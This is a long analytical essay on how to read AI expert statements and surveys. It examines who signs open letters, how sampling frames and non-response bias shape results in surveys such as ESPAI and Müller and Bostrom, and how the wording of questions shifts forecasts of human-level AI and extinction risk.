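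A signed statement makes it common knowledge only that the signers accepted its wording. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, hoped for more from *Pacing the Frontier*. In his comment on it, he expected coordination to become possible once people in the United States and China, and at the rival laboratories, knew that the others wanted to slow down too. But Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic signed the same text while believing that the current pace was not yet dangerous. He wanted the option to slow down in case it became so. Because the cautious wording attracted people like Hadfield, the list couldn't establish that everyone on it wanted to slow down. It also couldn't show what Chinese researchers thought, since all but 18 of the 1,134 signatures on the first day came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta.

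### What a signature shows

Struckman and Kupiec, then students at MIT, asked early signers of the pause letter why they had signed. They sent 143 emails, to the first hundred signers whose addresses were public and to nearly all the early signers connected with MIT. They received 37 contributions, 21 through interviews and the rest through one of two questionnaires. The study was a course project and was not peer reviewed, and the students acknowledged that the sample was small and biased. It did not include people who had refused to sign.

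Almost none of the participants had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive, doubted that any signer expected one. Most participants also did not share the letter's more apocalyptic fears. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the letter's request and its reasons were wrong, and one anonymous signer had not read the whole letter.

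Every participant thought AI development was going too fast, and they signed the letter because they wanted someone to pay attention. Several had regulators in mind, including the roboticist Alan Winfield, who said that "a thousand signatures won't make a difference" but regulators would. Others wanted to reach the public, and Baeza-Yates expected the famous names on the list to help. Peter Reiner, who studies the ethics of neuroscience, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious, because a firm that slowed down could point to outside pressure.

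These interviews took place in April and May 2023, after weeks of public argument about the letter. By then it was clear that no pause was coming, and some signers may have played down hopes they had held in March. Even so, hindsight does not easily explain Vardi's answer.

People sometimes sign a statement despite disagreeing with some of its clauses. A professor who has no model to stop training can sign a text he mostly rejects because he likes its general direction and the attention it will get. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in Johannesburg, said he weighed it up and found that the sentiment matched his beliefs "on average". The details matter more to people who would have to carry them out, or whose employers would. This may be why thousands of academics signed the pause letter but the heads of the largest laboratories did not.

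Seventy of the first-day signers of Pacing the Frontier, about 6% of the total, published their reasons. Several described what they had seen at work. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the first stage of model training at Anthropic, wrote that the models were doing more of his team's work every month, including designing and analysing experiments. His account is more useful to an outsider than his name alone, because few people can observe this.

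Others explained how little they were agreeing to. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that pacing AI "could do more harm than good" if done carelessly, but he preferred a planned mechanism to one improvised in a crisis. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his signature "a bit of a conflicted endorsement" because he distrusted what any government might do with such powerful technology. Lauren Deason of Meta wanted much more clarity about what the ability to pace AI would mean. Micah Carroll of OpenAI went further than these signers, and thought that the world might soon need an international slowdown or even an indefinite ban.

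The signers agree that somebody should work out how to slow AI development before anyone needs to, which is the statement's only request. They want different things to happen next, and on that point The Decoder was right to conclude that they "don't actually agree with each other".

The share of employees who signed is also hard to interpret. Andrew Trask, whose figures thezvi quotes, divided the number of signers by the number of staff on LinkedIn and got 9.8% for Anthropic, 3.3% for OpenAI and 1.9% for Google and its DeepMind laboratory. Anthropic's chief executive had signed and the company had endorsed the statement, so its employees risked less by signing. Anthropic may also hire more people who worry about AI.

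Finally, some signatures may be false, because an open web form lets people enter someone else's name. The Future of Life Institute's page for the pause letter has a notice for anyone who believes that their signature "has been added in error". Struckman and Kupiec reported more than 50,000 signatures within two months, while the page now gives 31,810. The institute doesn't explain the difference there, but removing duplicates and names it could not verify would lower the total.

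The Center for AI Safety confirmed the signers of its extinction statement by email or personal contact, according to its press release. That is easier with a few hundred well-known people than with tens of thousands of strangers. The organisers of the Pro-Human AI Declaration ask endorsers to use an institutional email address if they can. These checks delay publication when a statement is getting the most attention, but skipping them can defeat the purpose of the list. In the invented company, a forged signature from Chloe could persuade Dev to speak, and he would then have less support than he had counted on.

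## Who counts as an expert and who answers

Anyone could sign the pause letter online, but the organiser of a survey has to start with a list of people to ask, called a sampling frame. No ready-made list of AI researchers exists, so organisers have built their own from conference programmes, citation counts and published papers. They define the field differently, and most of the people they contact never answer.

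### Whom the organisers ask

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) combines responses from four groups. In 2012 and 2013, the two Oxford philosophers sent a short questionnaire to attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, attendees of two conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI), members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and the 100 most-cited living authors in AI. They described the philosophy group as often critical of claims that progress would be easy, and the AGI group as committed to the view that AI research should return to general intelligence. They knew both groups because they had organised or hosted all three conferences.

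The Greek researchers received 46% of the invitations but supplied 15% of the answers, while the AGI group received 20% and supplied 42%. Müller and Bostrom defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. On average, the AGI group gave a 24% chance that the long-run effect of HLMI would be an existential catastrophe, and the Greek group gave 6%. The published average for all four groups was 18%. Weighting each group by its invitations instead of its answers would lower the average to about 12%.

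ESPAI uses publication as its test of expertise. For the 2023 survey, the organisers wrote to everyone they could reach who had published in 2022 at one of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. They collected about 21,800 names and found 18,459 working email addresses. Anyone can check such a rule, and it gives the organisers little room to favour people who agree with them. Slate Star Codex preferred the 2016 survey to Müller and Bostrom's because it did not oversample people from "weird futurist conferences".

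A rule that defines experts by publication counts a student who was the sixth author of one paper as much as the head of a laboratory, and it leaves out an engineer who trains models at a company but doesn't publish. Some of the employees who signed Pacing the Frontier may be in that engineer's position.

O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London drew on a wider group. They listed 165,226 people who had written papers posted between January 2020 and February 2024 in four AI-related categories of arXiv, a free online archive, and invited a random selection of them. They chose arXiv partly because researchers at companies use it too. The list could include an astronomer who used machine learning to sort galaxies or a sociologist who studies chatbots, but ESPAI would invite them only if they had also published at one of its six venues. About one in twenty of the London respondents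 said their job involved AI only slightly or not at all.

LEAP's organisers question the same people repeatedly, so they can see when individuals change their minds. ESPAI's organisers invite a new list of authors each time, so a change in their results could also come from a change in who answered. But the results of a panel like LEAP's depend on whom the organisers approach and who keeps answering. LEAP also includes superforecasters, people who have predicted unusually accurately in forecasting tournaments but may know much less about AI than the researchers do.

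Attendees of a safety summit are a much narrower group. In February 2026, 59 people who were about to attend the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field of existential risk, answered a survey and agreed to share the results. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, while the median in the 2023 ESPAI was 5% for a similar question about the next hundred years. People who think AI is harmless rarely choose to work on its existential risks, so the summit figure reflects the views of people who work on the problem, not of AI researchers in general.

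The table lists the surveys with a known response rate. The numbers of people invited to the Sandberg and Bostrom, ESPAI 2022, and Bao and colleagues surveys are estimates based on the number of answers and the response rate.

| Survey | People on the list | Invitations | Answers | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011 | Attendees of a conference on machine intelligence | about 85 | 35 | 41% |
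| Müller and Bostrom, 2012 | Attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 | 49% |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012 | Attendees of two AGI conferences | 111 | 72 | 65% |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2013 | Members of the Greek AI association | about 250 | 26 | 10% |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2013 | The 100 most-cited living authors | 100 | 29 | 29% |
| Etzioni, 2016 | Fellows of the AAAI | 193 | 80 | 41% |
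| ESPAI 2016 | Authors at major AI conferences | 1,634 | 352 | 22% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | Authors at two leading machine-learning conferences | 2,652 | 524 | 20% |
| ESPAI 2022 | Half the authors at the same two conferences | about 4,300 | 738 | 17% |
| Michael and colleagues, 2022 | Authors at computational linguistics conferences | 6,323 | 327 | 5% |
| ESPAI 2023 | Authors at six leading AI venues | 18,459 | 2,778 | 15% |
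| University College London, 2024 | Authors of AI papers on arXiv | 99,516 | 5,318 | 5% |
| Bao and colleagues, 2025 | Corresponding authors of AI papers in a citation database | about 29,000 | 2,352 | 8% |

Organisers count responses differently. The London team reports a response rate of 7.6%, which includes everyone who started the survey, while the table counts only people who finished it. If only finishers are counted, the rate for ESPAI 2023 would be 14%, still nearly three times the London rate on the same basis. In *FAQ*, a reply to critics of her method, ESPAI's leader Katja Grace puts the London rate lower, at 4%, by counting only the 4,260 responses that the team analysed. She objects that the team excluded a fifth of the completed surveys. The team had kept only people who ticked a consent box, which is an ordinary reason to exclude the others.

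### Etzioni's poll and the reply to it

In September 2016 Oren Etzioni, the head of the Allen Institute for AI, published an article in *MIT Technology Review* with a headline denying that experts see superintelligent AI as a threat to humanity. He complained that Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* took its data on when human-level AI would arrive mainly from surveys of researchers. He then presented his own poll of people he thought were better placed to know.

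AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019) reports that in March 2016 the AAAI sent one anonymous question on Etzioni's behalf to 193 of its Fellows. The AAAI gives that title to researchers who have made major contributions, usually over at least ten years. The question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when "we will achieve" it. Of the 80 who answered, none chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% more than 25 years, and 25% never.

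Etzioni combined the last two groups and concluded that about 92% of the Fellows thought superintelligence was beyond the foreseeable horizon, BioEdge reported. One Fellow commented: "Way, way, way more than 25 years. Centuries most likely. But not never."

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, and Stuart Russell, who had answered Etzioni's question himself, thought Etzioni had misread the results. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, they pointed out that he had asked for a date, not about a threat, and then treated a distant date as a sign that people weren't worried. Russell had chosen "more than 25 years" and was worried all the same. Bostrom, too, expected later dates than his own surveys had found. Dafoe and Russell argued that, by Etzioni's logic, people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change.

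They also rejected the suggestion that Bostrom had asked the wrong people, since he and Müller had surveyed the 100 most-cited authors. More than half of those who replied gave at least a 15% chance that the effect of human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad. This is good evidence against the view that only enthusiasts at AGI conferences worry, but only 29 of the 100 replied, so "more than half" could mean 15 people.

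The two surveys' findings about dates are fairly consistent. The most-cited authors' median year for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2050, and they gave superintelligence an even chance of following within 30 years. Someone with those views would have chosen "more than 25 years" in 2016. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) reported that Dafoe and Russell's more detailed analysis had found the results similar. FHI was not a neutral source, since it was Bostrom's institute and Dafoe was one of its research associates, but anyone can check the comparison from the published figures.

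The choice of experts mattered more for risk. The most-cited authors gave an existential catastrophe an average chance of 8%, a third of the AGI group's figure. Etzioni was therefore right to care about who was answering, but his single question about timing didn't measure how worried his Fellows were. It also didn't distinguish a Fellow who gave superintelligence a 40% chance within 25 years from one who gave it no chance in that time, because both would probably have ticked the same box.

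Etzioni replied on 2 November. He apologised for quoting an anonymous Fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He said both sides agreed that scientists should assess claims about AI risk with data, but he still disagreed with the other side on many details.

Neither side knew the views of the experts who did not respond. Etzioni got no answer from 113 of the 193 Fellows he surveyed, and Müller and Bostrom got none from 71 of their 100 most-cited authors.

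### How non-response distorts a result

Müller and Bostrom saw this problem coming. Their invitation asked people to respond "even (or especially) if you think this exercise is futile or misguided". The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI who had given a keynote at the 2011 philosophy conference, refused anyway. He called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time, and thought any talk of imminent superintelligence was misguided. If people like Dreyfus refuse more often than people who expect HLMI soon, the survey will make the field look more expectant than it is. This is non-response bias, and its size depends on two things:

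bias = (1 − response rate) × (mean of respondents − mean of non-respondents)

The formula follows because everyone on the list either responds or does not. The true mean is the response rate times the respondents' mean, plus the non-response rate times the non-respondents' mean. Subtracting this from the respondents' mean gives the bias.

In ESPAI 2023, 47% of respondents to one question on extinction or similar disempowerment gave it at least a 10% chance. The response rate was 15%. If only 30% of non-respondents would have given such an answer, the true share is about 33%, and the survey result is too high by 0.85 × (47 − 30), or about 14 percentage points. A journalist who wrote that nearly half of AI researchers held this view would then be wrong, even though nobody had lied and the organisers had counted correctly.

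The 30% figure for non-respondents is hypothetical, because nobody knows what they think. If none of them held the view, the true share would be 7%. If all of them did, it would be 92%. Nobody expects either extreme, but the response rate alone can't rule them out.

The formula doesn't include the number of answers. A larger sample reduces random error, which comes from chance in who is sampled, but it doesn't remove a systematic difference between people who answer and people who don't. The London survey had more respondents than ESPAI 2023 but, judged by response rate alone, is more exposed to non-response bias. Raising the response rate also helps less than one might hope. If ESPAI 2023's rate had doubled to 30% and the gap between the two groups had stayed at 17 points, the bias would have fallen only from 14 points to 12.

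The formula also does not cover people who were never on the list. People at the AGI conferences had the highest response rate in the table, but even if all of them had answered, the results would have shown only what people at AGI conferences thought.

The direct way to find out how non-respondents' views differ is to ask some of them again. Müller and Bostrom picked 28 at random, 11 from the philosophy conference and 17 of the most-cited authors, and pressed them by personal email. Three replied. Two were most-cited authors, and both expected HLMI earlier than their group's average. The third expected it earlier than the philosophy group's mean but later than its median. Müller and Bostrom found no sign that non-respondents expected HLMI later, but conceded that three people were too few for a confident judgment. These three also agreed to answer when pressed, so they may have little in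 common with people as opposed to the exercise as Dreyfus.

### What ESPAI's organisers did about it

Grace and colleagues tried to raise the response rate in ways that would attract people regardless of their opinions. In a pilot, they offered $50, or an equivalent donation to charity, to 5% of the addresses and nothing to another 5%. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so they offered the money to everyone. They also announced the survey in advance and sent at least four reminders. The survey took a median of about 16 minutes, so the $50 gave even people with little interest in the subject a reason to take part.

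The 15% response rate is normal for a survey of this kind. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median rate was 26%, with about 10% expected for lists of more than 20,000 people. But the results can still be heavily biased if the people who didn't respond hold different views from those who did.

The organisers also hid the topic as far as they could. The invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. But it included some of the organisers' names and affiliations and links to earlier surveys, so a recipient who knew AI Impacts might have guessed that there would be questions about extinction. In 2022 Grace had tried invitations with different logos, including that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and some with none. Every combination of logos got a response rate of 8% to 9% before reminders. She acknowledged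 that this was not a careful experiment, because she was also changing other parts of the invitation.

Few people left the 2023 survey because of what they saw in it. Of the 3,270 people who opened it, 492 left without answering anything. They could have seen only the first three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction. They make up about 3% of all non-respondents. Of the people who started answering, 95% reached the end.

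Grace considers the worst case for these dropouts, in which the 5% who left early were the least worried and another 5%, the next least worried, skipped the extinction question. The true median among people who started would then be at about the 45th percentile of the recorded answers, where the answer is still 5%. So dropouts cannot explain the headline median.

The same reasoning doesn't work for the roughly 15,000 people who never opened the survey. If they were all less worried than the least worried respondent, the true median would be lower than any answer in the data. A commenter called lilly argued under *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) that researchers who don't worry about AI risk may not have opened the survey and would have answered differently. Hiding the risk questions makes this less likely, but a researcher who thinks all speculation about the future of AI is pointless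 could still have deleted the vague invitation.

Grace and colleagues looked up public information about random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents to see which groups responded less. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person on the list, and people in Asia were 84% as likely.

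These differences affect the results only if the groups also hold different opinions. Women tended to expect less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, but they made up only about a tenth of the people on the list, so correcting for their underrepresentation would change little. Respondents who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) about 11 years earlier than the others, and according to Grace they also gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment. Including them in proportion to their numbers would therefore make the results more worrying.

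The comparison can detect only bias that shows up in public records. Two assistant professors might be the same age, live in the same city and have the same number of citations, but one takes the survey because she is curious about superintelligence, while the other thinks the subject is silly and ignores it. The organisers' checks would find no difference between them.

They also asked how much respondents had already thought about the subject. Only 7.6% had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive, and 10.3% had thought that much about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Committed safety researchers would almost certainly be among that 10.3%, so they can't have made up most of the sample. Among respondents who had thought about those impacts only "a little" or "very little", Grace found that the median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment was also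 5%.

This is the best of ESPAI's checks, and it rules out the most common suspicion, that worried enthusiasts produced the 5% median. But the share giving at least 10% could still be somewhat too high if people who had thought a lot about the subject were overrepresented, because they gave somewhat higher probabilities. The check also can't correct for missing sceptics. Even the respondents who had barely thought about AI risk had agreed to spend a quarter of an hour on a survey about AI's future, and a sceptic like Dreyfus would not have agreed to that.

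In 2024 Grace added a link that people could use to say why they were declining. Only 12 people out of tens of thousands used it. Two of them wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research. One mentioned advocacy for slowing AI, and the other mentioned attention to long-term risks at the expense of systemic problems. Grace thought that such objectors might make up at most 10% of non-respondents, and that their absence would have little effect. By the formula, if a tenth of the non-respondents put the chance of extinction or disempowerment below 10% and the rest resembled the respondents, the 47% would fall only to 43%. But 12 volunteered explanations are not enough to show that the true share of objectors is as low as a tenth.

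As a stronger test, Grace suggests paying some people much more than $50. If the organisers chose those people at random and many more of them responded, the extra answers would come from researchers who would not otherwise have responded. A large difference between their answers and everyone else's would show that non-response was distorting the results, and in which direction. Some people would refuse any amount, so the test would still miss their views.

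## How the wording of a question changes the forecast

A survey's result depends on what the organisers ask, even if everyone invited responds. Surveys define human-level AI in different ways, so two of them can report dates decades apart even if their respondents agree about the future. Answers can also change when the wording differs but the substance stays the same, which psychologists call a framing effect. In ESPAI 2023, one change to the question moved the expected arrival of human-level AI by 17 years, and another moved it by 69.

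### What counts as human-level

Müller and Bostrom asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) that could match a typical human in most professions. ESPAI's organisers use the same term for something harder to build, unaided machines that "can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They tell respondents to judge feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore any advantage that comes from being human, as in jury service.

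A machine that matched the average accountant, driver and teacher, but cost ten times their salaries to run, could satisfy Müller and Bostrom's definition. It would fail ESPAI's on both quality and cost. Any machine that met ESPAI's definition would also meet Müller and Bostrom's, so a consistent respondent can't forecast an earlier date for ESPAI's. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues made this point about the first ESPAI in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). They had based their definition on Müller and Bostrom's but made it more demanding, so they expected the older survey to give earlier dates, other things being equal.

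Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave a median year of 2040 for a 50% chance of HLMI, while the 2016 ESPAI forecast was 2061. The two surveys defined HLMI differently, so the later date doesn't necessarily mean that researchers became less optimistic in the roughly three years between them. The definitions may not explain the whole 21-year gap, because the organisers also asked different people and combined the answers differently.

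Müller and Bostrom avoided terms such as "singularity" and "artificial general intelligence" so that people wouldn't associate the questionnaire with a particular camp. But their own definition was unclear in places. They later wished they had said whether "most" meant most professions or the professions that most people work in. A machine that could replace drivers, shop assistants and clerks might do the jobs of a large share of workers but still fail at most professions, since many professions employ few people. The definition also referred to a "typical human", and one expert replied that they couldn't say what that was.

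Some evidence also comes from people who answered questions about more than one definition of AGI. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent months forecasting threats to humanity. Hadshar, writing with the institute, reports that the superforecasters gave a 21% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI existed. A questionnaire after the tournament defined AGI as cheap AI systems that could fully substitute for human labour, or that changed the world as profoundly. The superforecasters gave only a 13% chance of this by 2070. The experts' figures also fell, from about 46% by 2050 to 25% by 2070.

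For a single event, the chance by 2070 can't be lower than the chance by 2050. News in the meantime is unlikely to explain the drop, because ChatGPT came out just as the second round began and would, if anything, have made people expect AGI sooner. The definition probably explains much of the drop, but other conditions changed too. Far fewer people had answered the question about Bostrom, and unlike respondents to the later questionnaire, they could discuss it with teammates and had an incentive to be accurate.

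### Every task or every job

ESPAI's organisers also asked some respondents about the full automation of labour (FAOL). An occupation is fully automatable when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers, and FAOL arrives when all occupations are fully automatable. As with HLMI, respondents were told to consider feasibility and ignore any advantage workers have simply because they are human.

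Grace and colleagues report that respondents in all three surveys put FAOL decades later than HLMI, although the two questions are nearly equivalent. If an occupation is a collection of tasks, machines that beat people at every task can also beat them at every occupation, so FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI.

| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
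| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

In 2023, 1,714 people answered the HLMI question and 774 answered the FAOL question. The dates forecast for a 10% chance were much closer together, at 2027 for HLMI and 2037 for FAOL.

Grace and colleagues don't know why the gap exists. They call it a framing effect insofar as both questions describe the same event, but also consider that respondents may see tasks and occupations as less closely connected, or that other differences between the questions may have mattered.

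One such difference is that respondents asked about HLMI were told to assume science would continue "without major negative disruption", while those asked about FAOL were not. A researcher in the FAOL group who feared a world war or a long ban on AI could therefore allow for it by choosing a later date. That would make the FAOL forecast later, but respondents would have to expect a great deal of disruption for it to explain the 69-year gap.

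The question order also differed. The FAOL group first had to predict when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated and predict when that would happen. Someone who had just decided that machines wouldn't replace psychotherapists until 2130 could hardly give an earlier date for all occupations. A person answering the HLMI question had no such reminder, and might have pictured writing a report or driving a van when asked about "every task".

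Late dates also appear for a single named job, so the search for a last occupation can't be the whole explanation. In the 2016 survey, respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years and the automation of AI research in 109. For those from North America, the figures were 74 and 124 years. Taken literally, these answers mean that both groups expected machines to do every task decades before they could do the respondents' own job. AI researchers may think their own work is unusually hard to automate, but the same contradiction would also arise if people in general thought differently about jobs than about tasks.

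Respondents could reasonably expect machines to master all tasks before whole jobs, without contradicting themselves, if they took "task" to mean a well-defined piece of work. A head teacher, for example, writes timetables, calms angry parents and checks budgets, and an AI system might do each of these better when someone hands it the problem. But she also notices which problem needs attention first and lives with the consequences of last year's decisions. If respondents read "task" this narrowly, though, the 2047 forecast covers less than ESPAI's definition does, because noticing what needs doing is itself something workers do.

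In a third approach, Grace and colleagues asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they started working in it, instead of asking for a date. If an area had covered 40% of the distance in ten years, the remaining 60% would take another 15 years at the same pace. The median projection was 19 years. That is close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL, but it doesn't show that the HLMI date is better, because the calculation ignores any acceleration and a single area could reach human level long before AI can do everything.

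A journalist could therefore use the same survey to report that researchers expect machines to outdo humans within a generation, or not until the next century, without misquoting the results. Journalists who give a single date should at least mention which question it comes from.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

In another experiment, ESPAI's organisers kept the definition of HLMI the same and changed only how respondents gave their forecasts, assigning each person at random to one of two versions. Each forecast is a curve showing the probability that HLMI will have arrived by each future year. In the fixed-probabilities version, respondents get three probabilities and give the number of years until each is reached. In the fixed-years version, they get three periods and give the probability for each.

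The table shows the task for an invented respondent, Maya, with answers close to what each group gave on average.

| Version | What Maya sees | What she fills in | Her answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed probabilities | 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI | Years until each chance applies | 5, 17 and 60 years |
| Fixed years | The next 10, 20 and 40 years | Chance of HLMI within each period | 15%, 35% and 55% |

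In Maya's first set of answers, the chance of HLMI within 20 years is above 50%. In her second set it is only 35%, and a straight line between her last two answers reaches 50% after 35 years. If she had a settled view, all six numbers would lie on one curve, because both versions of the question cover the same forecast at different points. No real respondent saw both versions, so none could notice the contradiction.

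In the 2023 survey, the half of respondents given fixed probabilities put a 50% chance on HLMI within 17 years, or by about 2040. The half given fixed years reached the same probability after 34 years, or in about 2057. The published date of 2047 combines the two groups' answers. The organisers also found later dates with fixed years in 2016 and 2022.

Question format affects comparisons with older surveys. Müller and Bostrom used only fixed probabilities, so the closest match to their forecast of 2040 is the fixed-probabilities half of ESPAI 2023, which also gives 2040. The published ESPAI 2023 forecast of 2047 differs from theirs in both format and definition. Comparisons between ESPAI surveys are safer because all three used both formats. Even the fixed-years forecast in 2023, at 34 years, was shorter than the combined forecast of 37 years in 2022, so researchers seem to have brought their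 forecasts forward.

The reason the two versions differ is less clear. Someone who doubts that HLMI will ever arrive can easily write 1%, 2% and 5% beside three periods. If they are asked for the year when the chance reaches 90%, they have to either reject the premise by writing "never", which the organisers accepted, or come up with a year, as many people probably would. The fixed-years version may also influence people by making 40 years look like the far end of a reasonable range. The other timing questions went up to 50 years, but the HLMI question stopped at 40 because of a mistake in an earlier survey, which the organisers kept so that the results would be comparable.

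Some respondents misread the fixed-years question. About 200 gave probabilities that fell over time, which is impossible because an event that has happened by one date has also happened by any later date. Some of them may have thought they should divide 100% among the periods. The organisers removed these answers, along with answers adding up to 100% from anyone who had given falling probabilities elsewhere. But a person who gave no falling probabilities would have passed the checks even if she meant 20% for the first ten years, 30% for the next ten and 50% for the twenty after that. She would have meant a 50% chance within 20 years, but the organisers would have read her answers as 50% within 40. There is no way to know how many such answers remain, but they would all make the fixed-years forecast too late.

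When Grace and colleagues looked for guidance after the 2016 survey, they found that forecasting researchers had documented the same difference but had not established which version was more accurate. They therefore gave both equal weight. *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* (Zhu, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) compares the same two formats and notes that forecasting tournaments have commonly asked for probabilities, which is closer to ESPAI's fixed-years version. The more common format isn't necessarily more accurate, and equal weighting is reasonable when it is unclear which version to trust. But the average hides a large disagreement, so the 17 and the 34 are worth publishing next to it.

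### A list of rare events

The largest effect appeared when members of the public answered a question about extinction. Ezra Karger, the research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, described the experiment in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). After the 2022 tournament, his team asked several hundred college graduates, recruited online, to estimate the same risks as the superforecasters and experts. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 2%, between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3%, and Karger at first thought that his team hadn't needed to recruit experts.

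The team then asked the same people again, this time showing them a list of events with known odds, such as a coin landing on tails (1 in 2) and a person being killed by lightning (about 1 in 300,000). Participants completed the phrase "1 in X" instead of giving a percentage. Their median estimate for extinction from AI fell to 1 in 30 million.

The second estimate is 600,000 times smaller than the first. With eight billion people alive, a 2% chance of extinction amounts to 160 million expected deaths, and a chance of 1 in 30 million amounts to about 270. A government that took the first figure seriously would treat AI as an emergency, but it might worry more about accidental drowning if it relied on the second.

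It is unclear whether the second number is the true one, because the examples may have taught people how small a probability can be or simply given them small numbers to copy. In a follow-up, the team removed the rarest events from the list, and several participants chose the lowest odds that remained. Karger thought they might be poor at judging probabilities, or might only want to say that the risk was very low. The team had also changed the examples and the answer format together, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

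Asking for a percentage can also distort the forecast. Karger recalled an interview in which Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist about extinction from AI and put the chance at around 15%. She seems to have picked a number that sounded low on a scale from 0 to 100. People who use only whole percentages can't express a probability between zero and 1 in 100.

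AI researchers might do the same. Their median answer of 5% in ESPAI 2023 could be a considered estimate of 1 in 20, or it could mean "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out". Grace and colleagues expect researchers to be less easily swayed than the public because they know the subject and have quantitative training. They also found that respondents who had thought more about AI risk gave higher probabilities of extremely bad outcomes, whereas one might expect lower ones if practice with rare events generally reduced estimates.

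The first argument is plausible, but it is only a reason to expect an effect smaller than a factor of 600,000. If the effect on researchers were a thousandth as strong, it would still divide their median by 600, from 5% to less than 0.01%. The second argument is weaker than it looks, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to spend time thinking about it, and thinking about AI doesn't teach them the odds of other rare events, such as being struck by lightning.

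ESPAI's other checks can't settle this, because respondents gave a percentage for all three wordings of the extinction question. By September 2024, Karger's team had not tried the list on experts or superforecasters. Giving it to half of a future ESPAI sample would cost little and would show whether the figure stays near 5%. Until someone does that, the 5% is decent evidence that many researchers take the risk seriously, but poor evidence of how large they think it is. An open-ended question, like the one O'Donovan and colleagues asked about worries, avoids the problem because it doesn't ask for a number.

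Karger thinks researchers can test the formats on events with known frequencies, such as deaths from bee stings, even though no experiment can show which estimate of extinction is correct. In early results from a few hundred people, some ways of asking produced more accurate estimates than others. He was unsure whether this would hold in a larger sample. Even if it does, the best format for estimating deaths from bee stings may not be the best one for an event that has never happened.

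### Predicting the panel's vote

Survey organizers, like respondents, can misread a question. In its first report on LEAP in 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute described the answers to one question as if it had asked a different one.

The question described three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030. In the rapid one, AI writes prize-worthy novels, outcompetes any software engineer and independently develops new cancer treatments. In the slow one, AI is a useful assistant but does not transform society. Panellists predicted what percentage of the LEAP panel would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match for what had happened. On average, the experts predicted that 23% would choose the rapid scenario and 28% the slow one. The institute reported these percentages as the probabilities of the scenarios themselves.

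A predicted share of votes is different from a probability. In an election, a candidate whom everyone expects to get 55% of the vote may be almost certain to win. Suppose a LEAP panellist thinks there is a 20% chance of rapid progress, which is the figure readers would want to know. She expects 90% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario if it happens, and 10% to choose it if it doesn't. Her average prediction for the vote is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10%, or 26%. If she gives the single most likely result instead, she answers 10%.

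Yarrow Bouchard, a member of the Effective Altruism Forum, found the error in November 2025. Bouchard had first made a simpler objection, that the institute had left out the words "best matching". Panellists had only three options, so someone who expected hardly any progress would still have to count that future as slow. The institute quickly agreed to fix this but took longer to accept that the answers weren't probabilities. Another forum member, who writes as titotal, took over the argument and helped persuade the institute.

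By early December the institute had corrected both the report and its announcement. *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* now states that the average expert thinks "23% of LEAP panelists will say" the world most closely resembles the rapid scenario. A reader's comment below the announcement still quotes the original wording.

The institute asked about votes because it wants to score its forecasters, and people in 2030 may well disagree about which scenario came true, whereas anyone can count how the panel voted. Karger also replied that each of the report's five main findings had several pieces of evidence behind it. But the correction fixes only the institute's description of the question. At least one superforecaster had answered with his own probability, and others may have done the same, since the scenarios ran to several pages. The 23% therefore probably mixes predicted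 votes and personal probabilities in unknown proportions.

Asking people separately for their own forecasts and for their guesses about others' forecasts avoids this. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked AI researchers and members of the public to forecast when an AI system with subjective experience would exist, and to guess each group's median answer. For the year by which such a system had a 50% chance of existing, the typical guess was accurate for people's own group, but each group expected the other to give earlier dates. If the organisers had collected only the guesses and published them as forecasts, they would have made the same mistake as LEAP, and nobody would have had the data to correct it.

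## How many answers become one forecast

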